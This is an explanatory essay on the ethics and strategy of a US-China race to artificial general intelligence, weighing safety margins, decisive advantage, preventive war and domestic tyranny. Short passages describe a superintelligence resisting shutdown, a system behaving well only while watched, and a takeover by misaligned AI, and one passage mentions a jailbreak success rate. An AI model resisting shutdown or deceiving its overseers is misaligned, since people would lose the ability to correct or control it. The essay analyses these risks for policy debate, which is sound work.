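# Should a nation try to be first to artificial general intelligence? The ethics of accepting high risk to win a strategic race

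## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as people do. Several companies are trying to build it, most of them American or Chinese. Since about 2024, a growing number of American officials and company heads have argued that the United States must build it before China does. Many of them grant that AGI carries grave risks, including human extinction, and their critics reply that rushing makes those risks worse. The dispute is over how much danger a country may accept to be first. Philosophers, economists, scholars of international relations and AI researchers disagree about the facts as well as the ethics.

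Suppose a government's scientists report that the country's best laboratory could have AGI in a year. The laboratory plans to spend six months of that year testing the system, finding out why it behaves as it does, and fixing the problems the tests reveal. A rival is close behind and will probably be first unless the government cancels this safety work, in which case its own country probably will be. The scientists say the work would reduce the danger, but they cannot say by how much. The government must decide whether to cancel it.

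Governments often trade quality for speed. When a country rushes a fighter aircraft into service, it loses its own pilots, but rushing AGI could bring catastrophe to every other country too, including its rival. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a formal model of the race, assumes that whoever comes second also suffers if the winner's system fails. So a government that keeps its six months may still suffer the catastrophe if a careless rival goes first.

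### AGI and superintelligence

Researchers have not agreed on what counts as AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require it to perform most cognitive tasks at least as proficiently as the most competent humans. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, set a lower standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score it from 0% to 100% on the kinds of tests psychologists give people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects to that standard, arguing that human cognition is not itself general in any meaningful way.

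In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought so too. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. No generally accepted test exists. If Huang and Brockman are right, the United States has already won a race to AGI without coming to dominate anyone as a result. That suggests the label matters less than what a system lets its owner do.

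Superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people now say AGI when they mean ASI. But breadth of ability is separate from level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict text) were general but barely articulate.

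On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in federal usage (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). The order's definition covers everything that federal law already counts as AI (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026), which would seem to include spam filters. The industry still uses the word in its older sense, so it can mean something different in American government documents.

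### What a country could win or lose

Racers hope to win a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the phrase in 2014 for advantages sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". Advocates of racing seldom use it, but Mateusz, in an essay written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, argues that they mean the same thing by phrases such as "robust military superiority". In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) call a contest a race only if such an advantage is at stake. They note that countries don't run a GDP race, because growth has no finish line and a country that falls behind may catch up if no rival has a decisive advantage.

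A lead is the time by which one country's best AI is ahead of another's. The safety margin is the time, money and care that a developer puts into making a system safe, beyond what the fastest schedule would allow. In the example, a country eight months ahead could finish its six months of safety work and still arrive first. A country already behind would not come first even if it dropped the work. The dilemma exists because the lead is somewhere between zero and six months. Even a lead this short could become a large gap in power if AI systems come to do most AI research themselves, because each generation could then build the next much faster (an "intelligence explosion").

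Racing means giving up some safety to speed up AI development and reach AGI or ASI before a rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a racing country would also prioritize slowing its competitors. Refusing to sell a rival advanced chips, for example, lengthens the lead without taking time from safety work at home, though it may also make the rival less willing to sign any agreement.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against human intentions and nobody can stop or correct them. It doesn't require malice or consciousness. Developers train systems largely by rewarding what they do, which reveals little about why they do it, and a system that behaves well in training may behave differently in use. The alignment problem is the task of making AI act as its designers or users intend. Rendall and colleagues worry most that a superintelligence with some other goal could, as a by-product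 of pursuing it, use up resources that people need. It would also have reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because being switched off would defeat almost any goal it had. Humanity might go extinct, or survive with little say in what happens to it.

Domination is an outcome in which one state, or the group that runs it, can impose its will on everyone else, perhaps permanently. American writers usually mean domination by China, but to someone in Brazil or India, an American victory could also fit the definition. The winner's own citizens might not be safe either, since whoever controlled the AI might no longer need their consent. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home.

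Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or does something of comparable moral weight. Loss of control and domination could both meet that threshold. So could a war that one side starts to stop the other from reaching AGI. The race itself creates this danger, whoever is ahead.

### Why haste and safety compete

Computing power is the clearest case, since a chip that is running tests on one model can't also be training the next. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. It disbanded the team in 2024 and, according to press reports that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, never kept the promise. Safety and capability work also compete for scarce staff, since a researcher who can work out why a model misbehaves can often make it more capable too. Several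 safety researchers resigned from leading laboratories in 2024, complaining that release dates were taking priority over safety. Some faults appear only after a finished system has been studied for a while, so a developer in a hurry is less likely to find them before release.

Rendall and colleagues expect a race to lead to secrecy, which hampers outside criticism, and to make it harder for the two leading countries to work together on safety research.

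Huang is more optimistic, holding that "Trust and innovation are not in conflict." That is plausible for faults that customers notice, because an unreliable product sells badly. It is much less reassuring for a system capable enough to behave well only while its makers are watching.

Still, a month of delay does not always produce a month of progress on safety. Researchers need powerful systems to study, because what they learn from weak ones may not carry over, and powerful systems may themselves do part of the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, present this as one of the better arguments for it. If the argument is right, the timing of a delay may matter as much as its length. Six months would achieve little before the dangerous systems exist but could achieve a good deal once researchers have one in the laboratory.

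### Three different questions

People who ask whether a country should race may be asking any of three things.

One question is whether racing serves the nation's own interest. The right comparison is between racing and the nation's other options, which, as Mateusz points out, differs from comparing the nation with its rival at the end of the race. A country may finish well ahead of China and still be worse off than if neither had raced.

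Another question is whether racing is morally permissible, given that it endangers billions of people who have no vote in it. The last is whether racing is best for humanity as a whole, counting everyone's prospects equally.

Racing to build artificial general intelligence first could be good for a nation, good for humanity or morally permissible without being all three. If the United States won the race without an accident, the result might be very good for Americans but bad for people whose wishes the winner ignored. If a rival's victory would bring worldwide tyranny, racing might be best for humanity but ruin the country that raced, perhaps by provoking an attack. An act with the best expected result can still be wrong. For example, a surgeon may not operate on a patient who has refused, however good the odds. Conversely, many people think a government may favour its own citizens to some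 degree, even when this is not best for the world.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider only whether racing is in a country's self-interest, but they hold that their arguments also undermine the moral case for it. That seems right for the risk of extinction. If the risk is too great for a country that counts only its own people, it can hardly become acceptable when everyone else's lives count too. The inference is weaker for a country that would race mainly to protect others, since people sometimes have a duty to act against their own interest.

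### Four positions

Most participants stand somewhere near one of these:

- Race without reserve, and deal with safety along the way. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, came close to this in 2024 when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The government in the example drops the six months.
- Build a lead and spend part of it on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" some of it for extra alignment work at the critical moment.
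- Slow down together under an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum favour international cooperation, perhaps with some deterrence behind it, so that keeping the six months no longer means losing them to the rival.
- Do not build superintelligence until its makers have shown it to be safe, whoever else may be trying. Senator Bernie Sanders went at least this far in early December 2026, asking Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

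The last two involve three more terms. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. A moratorium is an agreed or imposed halt to developing AI beyond some level. Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that the others are keeping it.

How much an agreement can achieve depends on what each side wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only for fear that the other will. Reassurance can be enough to end a trust dilemma, but ending a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs, for instance by penalizing racing.

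### Who is competing

As of December 2026, the competitors are companies. The main American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In September these five and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord, whose terms Basu (2026) sums up in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Chinese developers include DeepSeek. Other countries also have AGI projects (a 2020 count cited by Rendall and colleagues found 72 projects in 37 countries), but only the United States and China are at the forefront. Both have nuclear weapons, so neither can easily force the other to stop. Whether China's government is racing at all is disputed.

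### What evidence can contribute

The government in the example needs to know how likely each outcome is if it keeps the six months and if it drops them. It also needs to judge how bad the outcomes are and what it may do to other people to avoid them, so no measurement could tell it what to do. Moral argument can help with these judgments. It can show that someone who holds a particular view about domination must also accept some view about acceptable risk, but it cannot supply the probabilities.

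Strategic arguments work out what would follow from being first or second to AGI, and they are only as good as their premises about what AGI can do and how rivals would respond. Formal models make these premises explicit and show which ones the result depends on. For example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into the parts that come from impatience, from harm falling on others, and from the contest itself. The numbers used in such models still have to come from other sources.

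History shows how governments acted under real pressure and can show whether they judged their rivals correctly, but the cases are few and none involved a technology that might itself slip out of human control. Surveys record what experts expect and what the public would tolerate, and experiments show how people choose in a simplified race, but a majority can be wrong about both the facts and the ethics. Observing the present competition shows most directly how long the lead is and whether the rival is hurrying, but these observations go out of date within months. Attempts at restraint help show what is feasible. If no one can verify an agreement to slow down, the government may have to choose among the other courses, even if it thinks agreement would have been best.

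## The strategic case for being first, and the objections to it

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the fullest case for racing in June 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his long essay *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human ones, and thinks a country that set them to work on weapons could make a century of military progress in less than ten years. He compares this advantage to the Gulf War of 1991, when an American-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years fought the world's fourth-largest army. The ground war lasted a hundred hours, and the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be equally decisive, and that a few months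 might be enough during an intelligence explosion.

Aschenbrenner most fears a dictator with this power. No dictatorship has been permanent so far, partly because rulers depend on soldiers and police who may turn against them. Robots programmed to obey would not turn against them. He says he favours democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are. A free society can discover that it was wrong and change course, but a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow might keep its mistakes for good.

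Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion later that year. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) he sees no strong reason to think that AI will inherently favour democracy, since it makes propaganda and surveillance easier. He therefore wants a coalition of democracies to gain a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one", by securing its supply of chips, growing quickly, and keeping key resources from its adversaries. The coalition would use its military superiority as a threat and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it, until even its worst adversaries did better by accepting the bargain than by competing. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union dissolved.

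The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission officially backed the idea in November 2024. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was a Manhattan-style AGI programme, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The government would work through contracts with AI companies, and the commission left the details to the executive branch. In an interview for Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), commissioner Michael Kuiken said that everyone seemed to be heading for AGI and that it was critical for the United States to be the first mover. His remarks include little of the reasoning behind that conclusion, so the case depends on what Aschenbrenner and Amodei wrote.

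Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, updates this argument with two imagined futures. In one, the United States has tightened its controls on chip exports and stopped Chinese developers from training their models on the output of American ones (distillation). By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, the United States has done neither, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by putting them to use faster. Anthropic would profit from both policies because they hold back its competitors, which is a reason to check the paper's claims against other sources.

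### The assumptions behind the case

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find four assumptions in arguments of this kind:

- Building AGI soon is technically feasible.
- Whoever controls AGI while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage.
- A nation's security and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage.
- Some other country is racing, or is likely to.

The objections are only to the claims that AGI would give the first nation to build it a decisive advantage and that a rival is racing to get there. The claim that AGI is feasible is the easiest to accept, now that some people in the industry say it already exists.

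### Would AGI give a decisive advantage?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that AGI would let one country dominate its rivals only if it raised that country's military power very suddenly and also defeated nuclear deterrence. The rise would have to be sudden because other countries could keep up or interfere during a gradual one. Deterrence would have to be defeated because a country that can still destroy its enemy's cities has not been dominated.

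Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could also neutralize a rival's nuclear deterrent. Better sensors might find even the quietest submarines, millions of mouse-sized drones could slip behind enemy lines and sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile left. The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). Rendall and colleagues report that he thinks countermeasures could thwart such methods, and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

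Fearon also asks how anyone can usefully define something no one can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something hard to conceive of isn't necessarily improbable. Viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. They compare people who speculate about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

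That is a fair point, but the same ignorance should also worry the country planning the attack. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China and still not think it worth losing one major city. A disarming strike would therefore have to work almost perfectly the first time, without a full rehearsal. A government might be able to carry one out but never be sure enough to try. So Fearon may be right about what a leader would dare to do, even if he is wrong about the capabilities of superintelligence.

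The other difficulty is how quickly a lead in AI could become military power. The coalition's lead in the Gulf War consisted of weapons that factories had already built and crews had trained on for years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and doubt that countries can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On this view, military strength still depends on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Aschenbrenner answers that robots will build them, but progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

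But software does not need a factory, and Anthropic says that a government could put a new ability to find software vulnerabilities to military use within weeks. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes a "wonder weapon" that gets past cyber defences and disables an enemy's command systems as possible, not as likely. If a decisive advantage comes quickly, it will probably come through cyberattacks, so the dispute depends largely on how well armed forces can protect their computers.

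### Would the advantage last?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI progress as a series of capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that at some level the leader can dominate a rival just one level below. But dominance may require a much wider gap, such as level 30 against level 15, which is hard to achieve and maintain.

Theft is one reason that racing may not produce a lead. People in the field generally put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level scale of computer security, and only the top level would stop a determined operation by a well-resourced state. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union despite its secrecy. Aschenbrenner, too, called it "trivial" for China to infiltrate American laboratories, and warned that a thief willing to skip precautions could use a stolen system to overtake its makers. If so, a country that gives up safety work before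 it has secured its laboratories accepts the risks of racing without gaining a lead.

Followers also have legitimate advantages. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite an argument by the policy researchers Miles Brundage and Grace Werner that each further advance takes more computing power and data than the last, so catching up takes fewer resources than pulling ahead. Distillation further reduces the resources needed to catch up.

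An intelligence explosion might change this, because a stolen copy would soon be out of date. But a country has a decisive advantage only while it controls its own systems, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that it would be most likely to lose control of them during an explosion. They conclude that a decisive advantage is less likely than advocates suppose. That seems right, but even a one-in-ten chance that a rival could dominate everyone would be a very serious matter for a government.

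Amodei's argument requires only a temporary advantage, provided the coalition could turn it into a lasting one. The coalition would have to strike a bargain or use force before its lead ended. An adversary that expected the lead to end in a year would have a reason to refuse the bargain and wait.

### How bad would losing be?

If the rival gained no decisive advantage, losing would be damaging but not final. Anthropic thinks the word "race" can mislead, since neither side would win for good, and its second, pessimistic scenario for 2028 roughly fits this description. In it, Chinese hackers have got further into American infrastructure, and Chinese data centres serve much of the world, especially poorer countries. The United States would be worse off but would still have its government and army. It is hard to see how avoiding that outcome could justify any appreciable risk of extinction. Only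 the stronger claim, that the winner could rule everyone else, could begin to justify that risk.

To support the stronger claim, Aschenbrenner cites how China's government treats people it already rules, such as the Uyghurs it has put in camps and the people of Hong Kong. He admits that he does not know its intentions abroad and that it might leave other countries alone. His evidence is therefore strongest for China's own citizens, who could lose whatever chance they have of a freer government, and probably next strongest for Taiwan, which China's government openly intends to take. It shows what such a government is willing to do to its opponents, but not that it wants to govern Americans.

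China also has reason to fear losing the race. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank IAPS, collects the arguments for and against the premise that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party would fall or China would stop being a great power. An "eternal 1991" is unlikely to reassure Beijing, since the Soviet Communist Party lost power that year. A writer in Current Affairs objects to Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies, arguing that the American military is itself dangerous in the wrong hands. The objection is polemical, but anyone who asks whether racing is good for humanity has to estimate how an American winner would behave, rather than assume it would behave well.

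### Is the rival racing?

Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that Americans should assume a "full-throated" Chinese effort was coming. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, do not think China yet appears bent on a race to superintelligence. Either way, China's behaviour depends partly on America's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country which starts racing gives its rival a reason to race, and may persuade it that mutual restraint is hopeless. Aschenbrenner's own account supports them, because he expects China's leaders to commit to a major effort once they see American progress, with software engineers automated and companies building trillion-dollar computing clusters.

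On the other hand, American companies are building those clusters for commercial reasons. The clusters would still exist if the government declined to race, and they might still alarm China. The predicted race could therefore come about even if nobody in Washington decided to start one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against a rival that is certain to race no matter what the country does. They call that case unrealistic, because no country is certain to race. But advocates of racing worry most about this case, and a government could be nearly convinced that it faces such a rival. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much one country's restraint can influence another.

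### Using a lead to buy safety

Aschenbrenner argues that a country could use part of its lead to work on safety, which should appeal to readers who fear the technology more than they fear China. At some point in an intelligence explosion, he writes, the leading country may need to stop for six months or move much of its computing power to alignment research. A two-year lead would give it time to do so, but a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety", and both sides would rush. Anthropic likewise expects close competition to push companies into releasing models before testing them properly, and to make governments reluctant to regulate.

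Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of the 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of last year. When American government testers used a common trick to bypass models' safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse by customers, and are weak evidence of whether either country's developers could control a superintelligence.

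If the argument works, it gives a country a reason to want a lead, but not necessarily to hurry, because a country can also lengthen its lead by guarding its laboratories or restricting its rival's supply of chips. Aschenbrenner most urgently demanded better security, and Anthropic's proposals are mainly about chips and distillation.

Hurrying is harder to defend on the grounds that a lead leaves time for safety work. If a government cancels six months of safety work to gain a six-month lead, it is no safer until it uses that lead for safety work. Even then, it has only made up for the work it canceled, unless safety work is more useful once researchers have dangerous systems to study. The trade also makes sense only if the country actually stops development to do that work.

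The leading nation would have to know how long its lead was before it could stop. Anthropic puts the American lead at "at least several months" and calls such estimates uncertain. A single theft could erase the lead without the leader noticing, so a cautious government would treat a measured lead of ten months as considerably shorter.

It would also need the practical ability to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer has a *capability frontier* (how powerful its systems are) and a *safety range* (how powerful a system it can handle safely). Safety research extends the range, and testing shows how close the frontier is to its limit. When the frontier is about to pass that limit, the developer has to hold back, which Carlsmith calls "capability restraint". Without restraint, the developer learns from the tests only that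 it is in danger. Much current safety research consists of such tests, and a race makes it harder to act on the results.

Faster development also means that researchers will have done less safety research by the time AI reaches each level of capability. If racing doubles the pace of development, they have half as long to learn from each generation of AI and use it in their work before a stronger one replaces it.

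A nation's lead can also be longer than that of any of its companies. The United States may be a year ahead of China while its leading laboratory is only weeks ahead of the next American one. If that laboratory paused alone, it would lose its place. The government would have to hold back all the American laboratories together, and it would need the legal power and the will to do so before the crisis came.

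Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States has the will to carry out Aschenbrenner's plan, which supposes that it would treat a safety regime as an important goal. They find that the Trump administration has pursued "global AI dominance" with little concern for alignment. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that Aschenbrenner's forecasts have held up less well on politics than on computing and energy, and that Washington has loosened export controls although Aschenbrenner expected it to tighten security.

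The argument reverses for a country that is behind, because it has no lead to use for caution. If it speeds up but stays second, it only shortens the leader's lead and leaves the leader less time to be careful. A trailing country that fears loss of control more than it fears the leader should therefore let the leader stay ahead. In practice, it may fear the leader more, or see no sign that the leader would use its lead for safety. Whether China should accept an American lead for the sake of everyone's safety therefore depends on whether the United States can show that it would use the lead that way.

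### War over the prize

Katzke and Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify a race to superintelligence strengthen the case against it. They accept, for argument's sake, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. Under those assumptions, they expect a race to bring war between great powers, loss of control and concentrated power at home. A country would have to get past all three to gain anything worthwhile by winning.

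A country about to lose its nuclear deterrent has little to gain by waiting, so it might attack first. It could target data centres and chip factories with cyber weapons or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the fighting limited. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for the United States, in which China erases the American lead if its spying works and has a reason to attack if it fails.

They see only a few ways round it. China might not realise what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no need to race either. The United States might hide its progress, but huge data centres and their supplies of power and chips are hard to conceal. Or China might hold off attacking because it thought it could still win, but that would require a close race, with no time to spare for safety. This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner, because the long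 lead he needs for safety is also the lead most likely to provoke an attack.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the incentives for a first strike will be "tremendous". His remedy is for the United States to offer China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the benefits of AI. But China would be relying on a promise that the United States could soon break without penalty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think preventive war is particularly plausible when a country will not or cannot credibly commit in advance to not dominating other countries.

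How likely is such an attack? Rendall and colleagues give reasons for doubt. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing a nuclear power over something that looks harmless is hard to imagine. But states have fought preventive wars before, and in the Cuban missile crisis the United States risked a nuclear one. The danger would be greatest if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. It would also be greater in a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. (Some writers hope to turn the threat of sabotage into a stable form of deterrence, but that would be a kind of restraint, not a way to win.)

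The risk of war depends on what leaders believe. If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents would survive, China has no need to attack, but it might do so anyway if it believed American talk of dominance. When advocates tell their own government that the winner takes everything, the rival's government hears it too. Katzke and Futerman cite Amodei's "robust military superiority" as the sort of phrase that could alarm China.

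### Could going faster make war less likely?

Rendall and colleagues worry as much about war by mistake as about a planned attack. Nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, and the available measurements are poor, so each side may overrate its own strength and fear that the balance is about to shift. If commanders hand decisions to AI systems, they will have less time to correct an error. They might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already crippled their forces.

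Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, draws the opposite conclusion about haste from the same uncertainty. In "Racing Toward Clarity", another essay in the Perry World House collection, she argues that faster development could make the world more stable by shortening the long period before AGI arrives. In her view, the danger comes largely from that period, when nobody knows who is ahead or what the technology will do.

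Bostrom distinguishes between state risks, which build up for as long as a situation lasts, and step risks, which come with a particular transition and can be reduced by handling it carefully. The risk of miscalculation while nobody knows who is ahead is mostly a state risk, and Kreps is right that haste shortens that period. The risk of losing control is mostly a step risk, and haste makes it worse. A government that followed Kreps's advice would be accepting a higher risk of losing control in exchange for a lower risk of miscalculation, and it would need some idea of the relative size of the two risks.

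Her argument also depends on AGI's arrival ending the uncertainty. Since there is no accepted test for AGI, governments might not agree that it had arrived. An unmistakable arrival in one country would end the uncertainty, but it would also show the other side that it had to act at once. Governments could also use the time before AGI to develop procedures for managing crises. The United States and the Soviet Union took decades to develop theirs for nuclear crises, and nothing comparable exists yet for advanced AI. In the same collection, Brundage takes the other side, warning that rapid development is already leading developers to cut corners and could end in catastrophic accidents or war.

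### Winning and then losing control

Even if the leader avoids a war, it could lose control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman argue that this is both worse and more likely if, as assumed, AI can provide a decisive advantage. A system that can defeat a superpower's armed forces can also defeat those of its maker. Losing control is also more likely because a decisive advantage probably requires a very fast jump in capability. Methods that control one generation of AI might fail on a far more powerful one, and there would be little time to find new ones.

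One objection is that a country might pull ahead gradually rather than in a fast jump. One reply is that its rivals would then see defeat coming and interfere, and that gradual progress tends to spread across borders. This makes a fast jump the more likely route to dominance, though not the only one.

They take no position on how likely loss of control is, so their argument shows only that the risk is higher if the case for racing is correct than if it is not. They say in their summary that the probability is high, but that does not follow from their argument. Someone who thought superintelligence would be easy to control could accept every step and still see a small risk. The argument is stronger against people like Aschenbrenner, who expects "extreme safety risks" during an intelligence explosion and wants to reach one first. The physicist Max Tegmark had earlier objected more broadly to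 the same strategy in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, arguing that it goes against American security interests whatever one's ethical preferences.

Rendall and colleagues also name three risks. They share war and loss of control with Katzke and Futerman, but their third is losing the race, rather than the concentration of power at home. At most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. That risk is real, but it is an odd reason not to compete, because a country that stays out could also lose. It counts against racing mainly if American haste prompts China to make an effort it would not otherwise have made.

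The two papers also make different assumptions about governments. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments are well informed and put survival first, and conclude from this that the countries are in a trust dilemma and could agree to hold back. Rendall and colleagues expect more confusion, including leaders who dismiss the danger until it is too late. Such confusion makes both a deliberate preventive attack and a sensible agreement less likely.

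An AGI that did what its makers wanted could still lead to catastrophe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe, and solving alignment would prevent only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI. Someone could still misuse the system, or a rival could start a preventive war. A series of rapid disruptions could bring down institutions one after another. People could also hand over so many decisions to AI, each for a good reason, that they no longer governed themselves. These problems are as much political as technical, and a race leaves too little time to make the laws and treaties needed to address them.

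### Tyranny at home

The last danger Katzke and Futerman describe is that a country wins the race and keeps control of its AI but loses its democracy. A company's executives, the head of a government project, or part of the security services might control the system. If it could overpower foreign armies, they could presumably use it to overpower anyone at home who stood in their way, which would make a coup far easier than it has ever been.

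Aschenbrenner describes this mechanism when he writes about dictators. Obedient machines would protect a ruler from coups and revolts, and that could happen in any country, not only China. In the United States, he puts his hope in "the wisdom of the Framers", meaning the separation of powers in the Constitution. But the separation of powers works partly because officials and soldiers can refuse illegal orders. Katzke and Futerman argue that a superintelligence would likewise need to put constitutional or moral principles above its operator's instructions. Deciding on those principles requires political philosophy and public debate as well as engineering, and a secret crash programme would allow very little philosophy or debate.

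They also suggest that superintelligence may be incompatible with democracy, so that the best we could hope for is a benevolent dictator. If so, racing to defend democracy would be self-defeating. But this claim seems too strong. The United States has elections, courts and a free press, so the people who controlled a superintelligence there would at least start under some legal restraint, while the Chinese Communist Party would start under much less. An advocate of racing can therefore argue that lasting tyranny is less likely if the United States wins, without claiming that a win would rule it out.

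How much lower depends on how the country wins. A government could require several independent bodies to approve any major use of the system, and could give courts and legislators staff who can inspect it. It could also have outside experts test whether the system would refuse an unlawful order from the president. Like the technical tests, this work takes months and is part of the safety margin. A government hurried enough to cancel the technical tests would probably cancel this work too, and would lose part of its reason for wanting to win.

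## Moral argument: weighing extinction against domination by a rival

During the Cold War, some people in the West said they would be "better dead than Red", meaning that losing to the Soviet Union would be worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear that officials will reason the same way about superintelligence, and will accept a 10% or greater chance of losing control of it rather than fall behind a rival. If several countries did this, each would expose the whole world to that risk, which the paper compares to Russian roulette.

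They would prefer governments to stay near a much stricter limit. In their account, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton how much risk was acceptable, and Compton said three in a million. The test went ahead because calculations put the risk lower than that. But Germany had already surrendered, so calling off the test would not have let Hitler win. A government that fears permanent domination has more to lose by holding back, and it is an open question how much more risk that could justify.

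### Russell and Hook

The philosophers Bertrand Russell and Sidney Hook argued sharply about the nuclear version of this question in the American magazine *The New Leader* in 1958. BRACERS (2004), a catalogue of Russell's correspondence, lists their July contributions as Russell's "Freedom to Survive" and Hook's "Bertrand Russell Retreats".

In *The Autobiography of Bertrand Russell*, Russell recalls Hook's view that human extinction would be better than Russian rule over the world. Russell answered that nobody knows the future, which might be far better than the past as long as people survive. His example was Kublai Khan, whom he admired and who ruled only a generation after the horrors of Genghis Khan. Russell admitted that Hook could have found plenty of counterexamples, and that his own argument rested more on hope than logic. He was firmer in *Has Man a Future?* (1961), where he wrote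 that past tyrannies had in time reformed or fallen, but that nobody could build anything on "a world of corpses". Economists would call this an argument from option value, because people who survive under a bad government keep the chance of a better one.

Hook's position in *The Cold War and the West*, a 1962 symposium in *Partisan Review*, was less stark than Russell's summary of it. He was convinced that there would be no nuclear war if the West was prepared to fight one, and he called it "the sheerest dogmatism" to predict that such a war would end all life. He also did not think that surrender would guarantee survival, because the Communist powers might later fight each other, and he warned that the West could end up "both Red and Dead". So he and Russell disagreed partly about probabilities.

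They also disagreed about values. Hook refused to accept survival at any moral cost. He thought it monstrous to say that right and wrong lose their meaning when nobody may be left alive. Even if everyone on a sinking ship were going to drown, he argued, it would still be wrong for them to behave like beasts in the rush for the lifeboats. He also asked why anyone should have died fighting Hitler if the survivors would accept a similar tyranny to save their own lives.

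The lifeboat example shows that people facing extinction still have duties, but not that the duty to resist a tyrant is stronger than the duty not to bring extinction about. The people who died fighting Hitler died for others who would outlive them. *The Quick and the Dead* (1958), published in Worldview, a journal of ethics and foreign affairs, similarly argues that a man may choose death for himself, but only for the sake of life for others. The journal's editors were answering the writer Irving Kristol, who had asked whether "no world should be preferable to some worlds", and they said it never could be.

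A world in which almost everyone was tortured without end would surely be worse than an empty one, so "never" seems too strong. But few people expect a rival government to create such a world, so answering Kristol's question does little to settle the actual choice.

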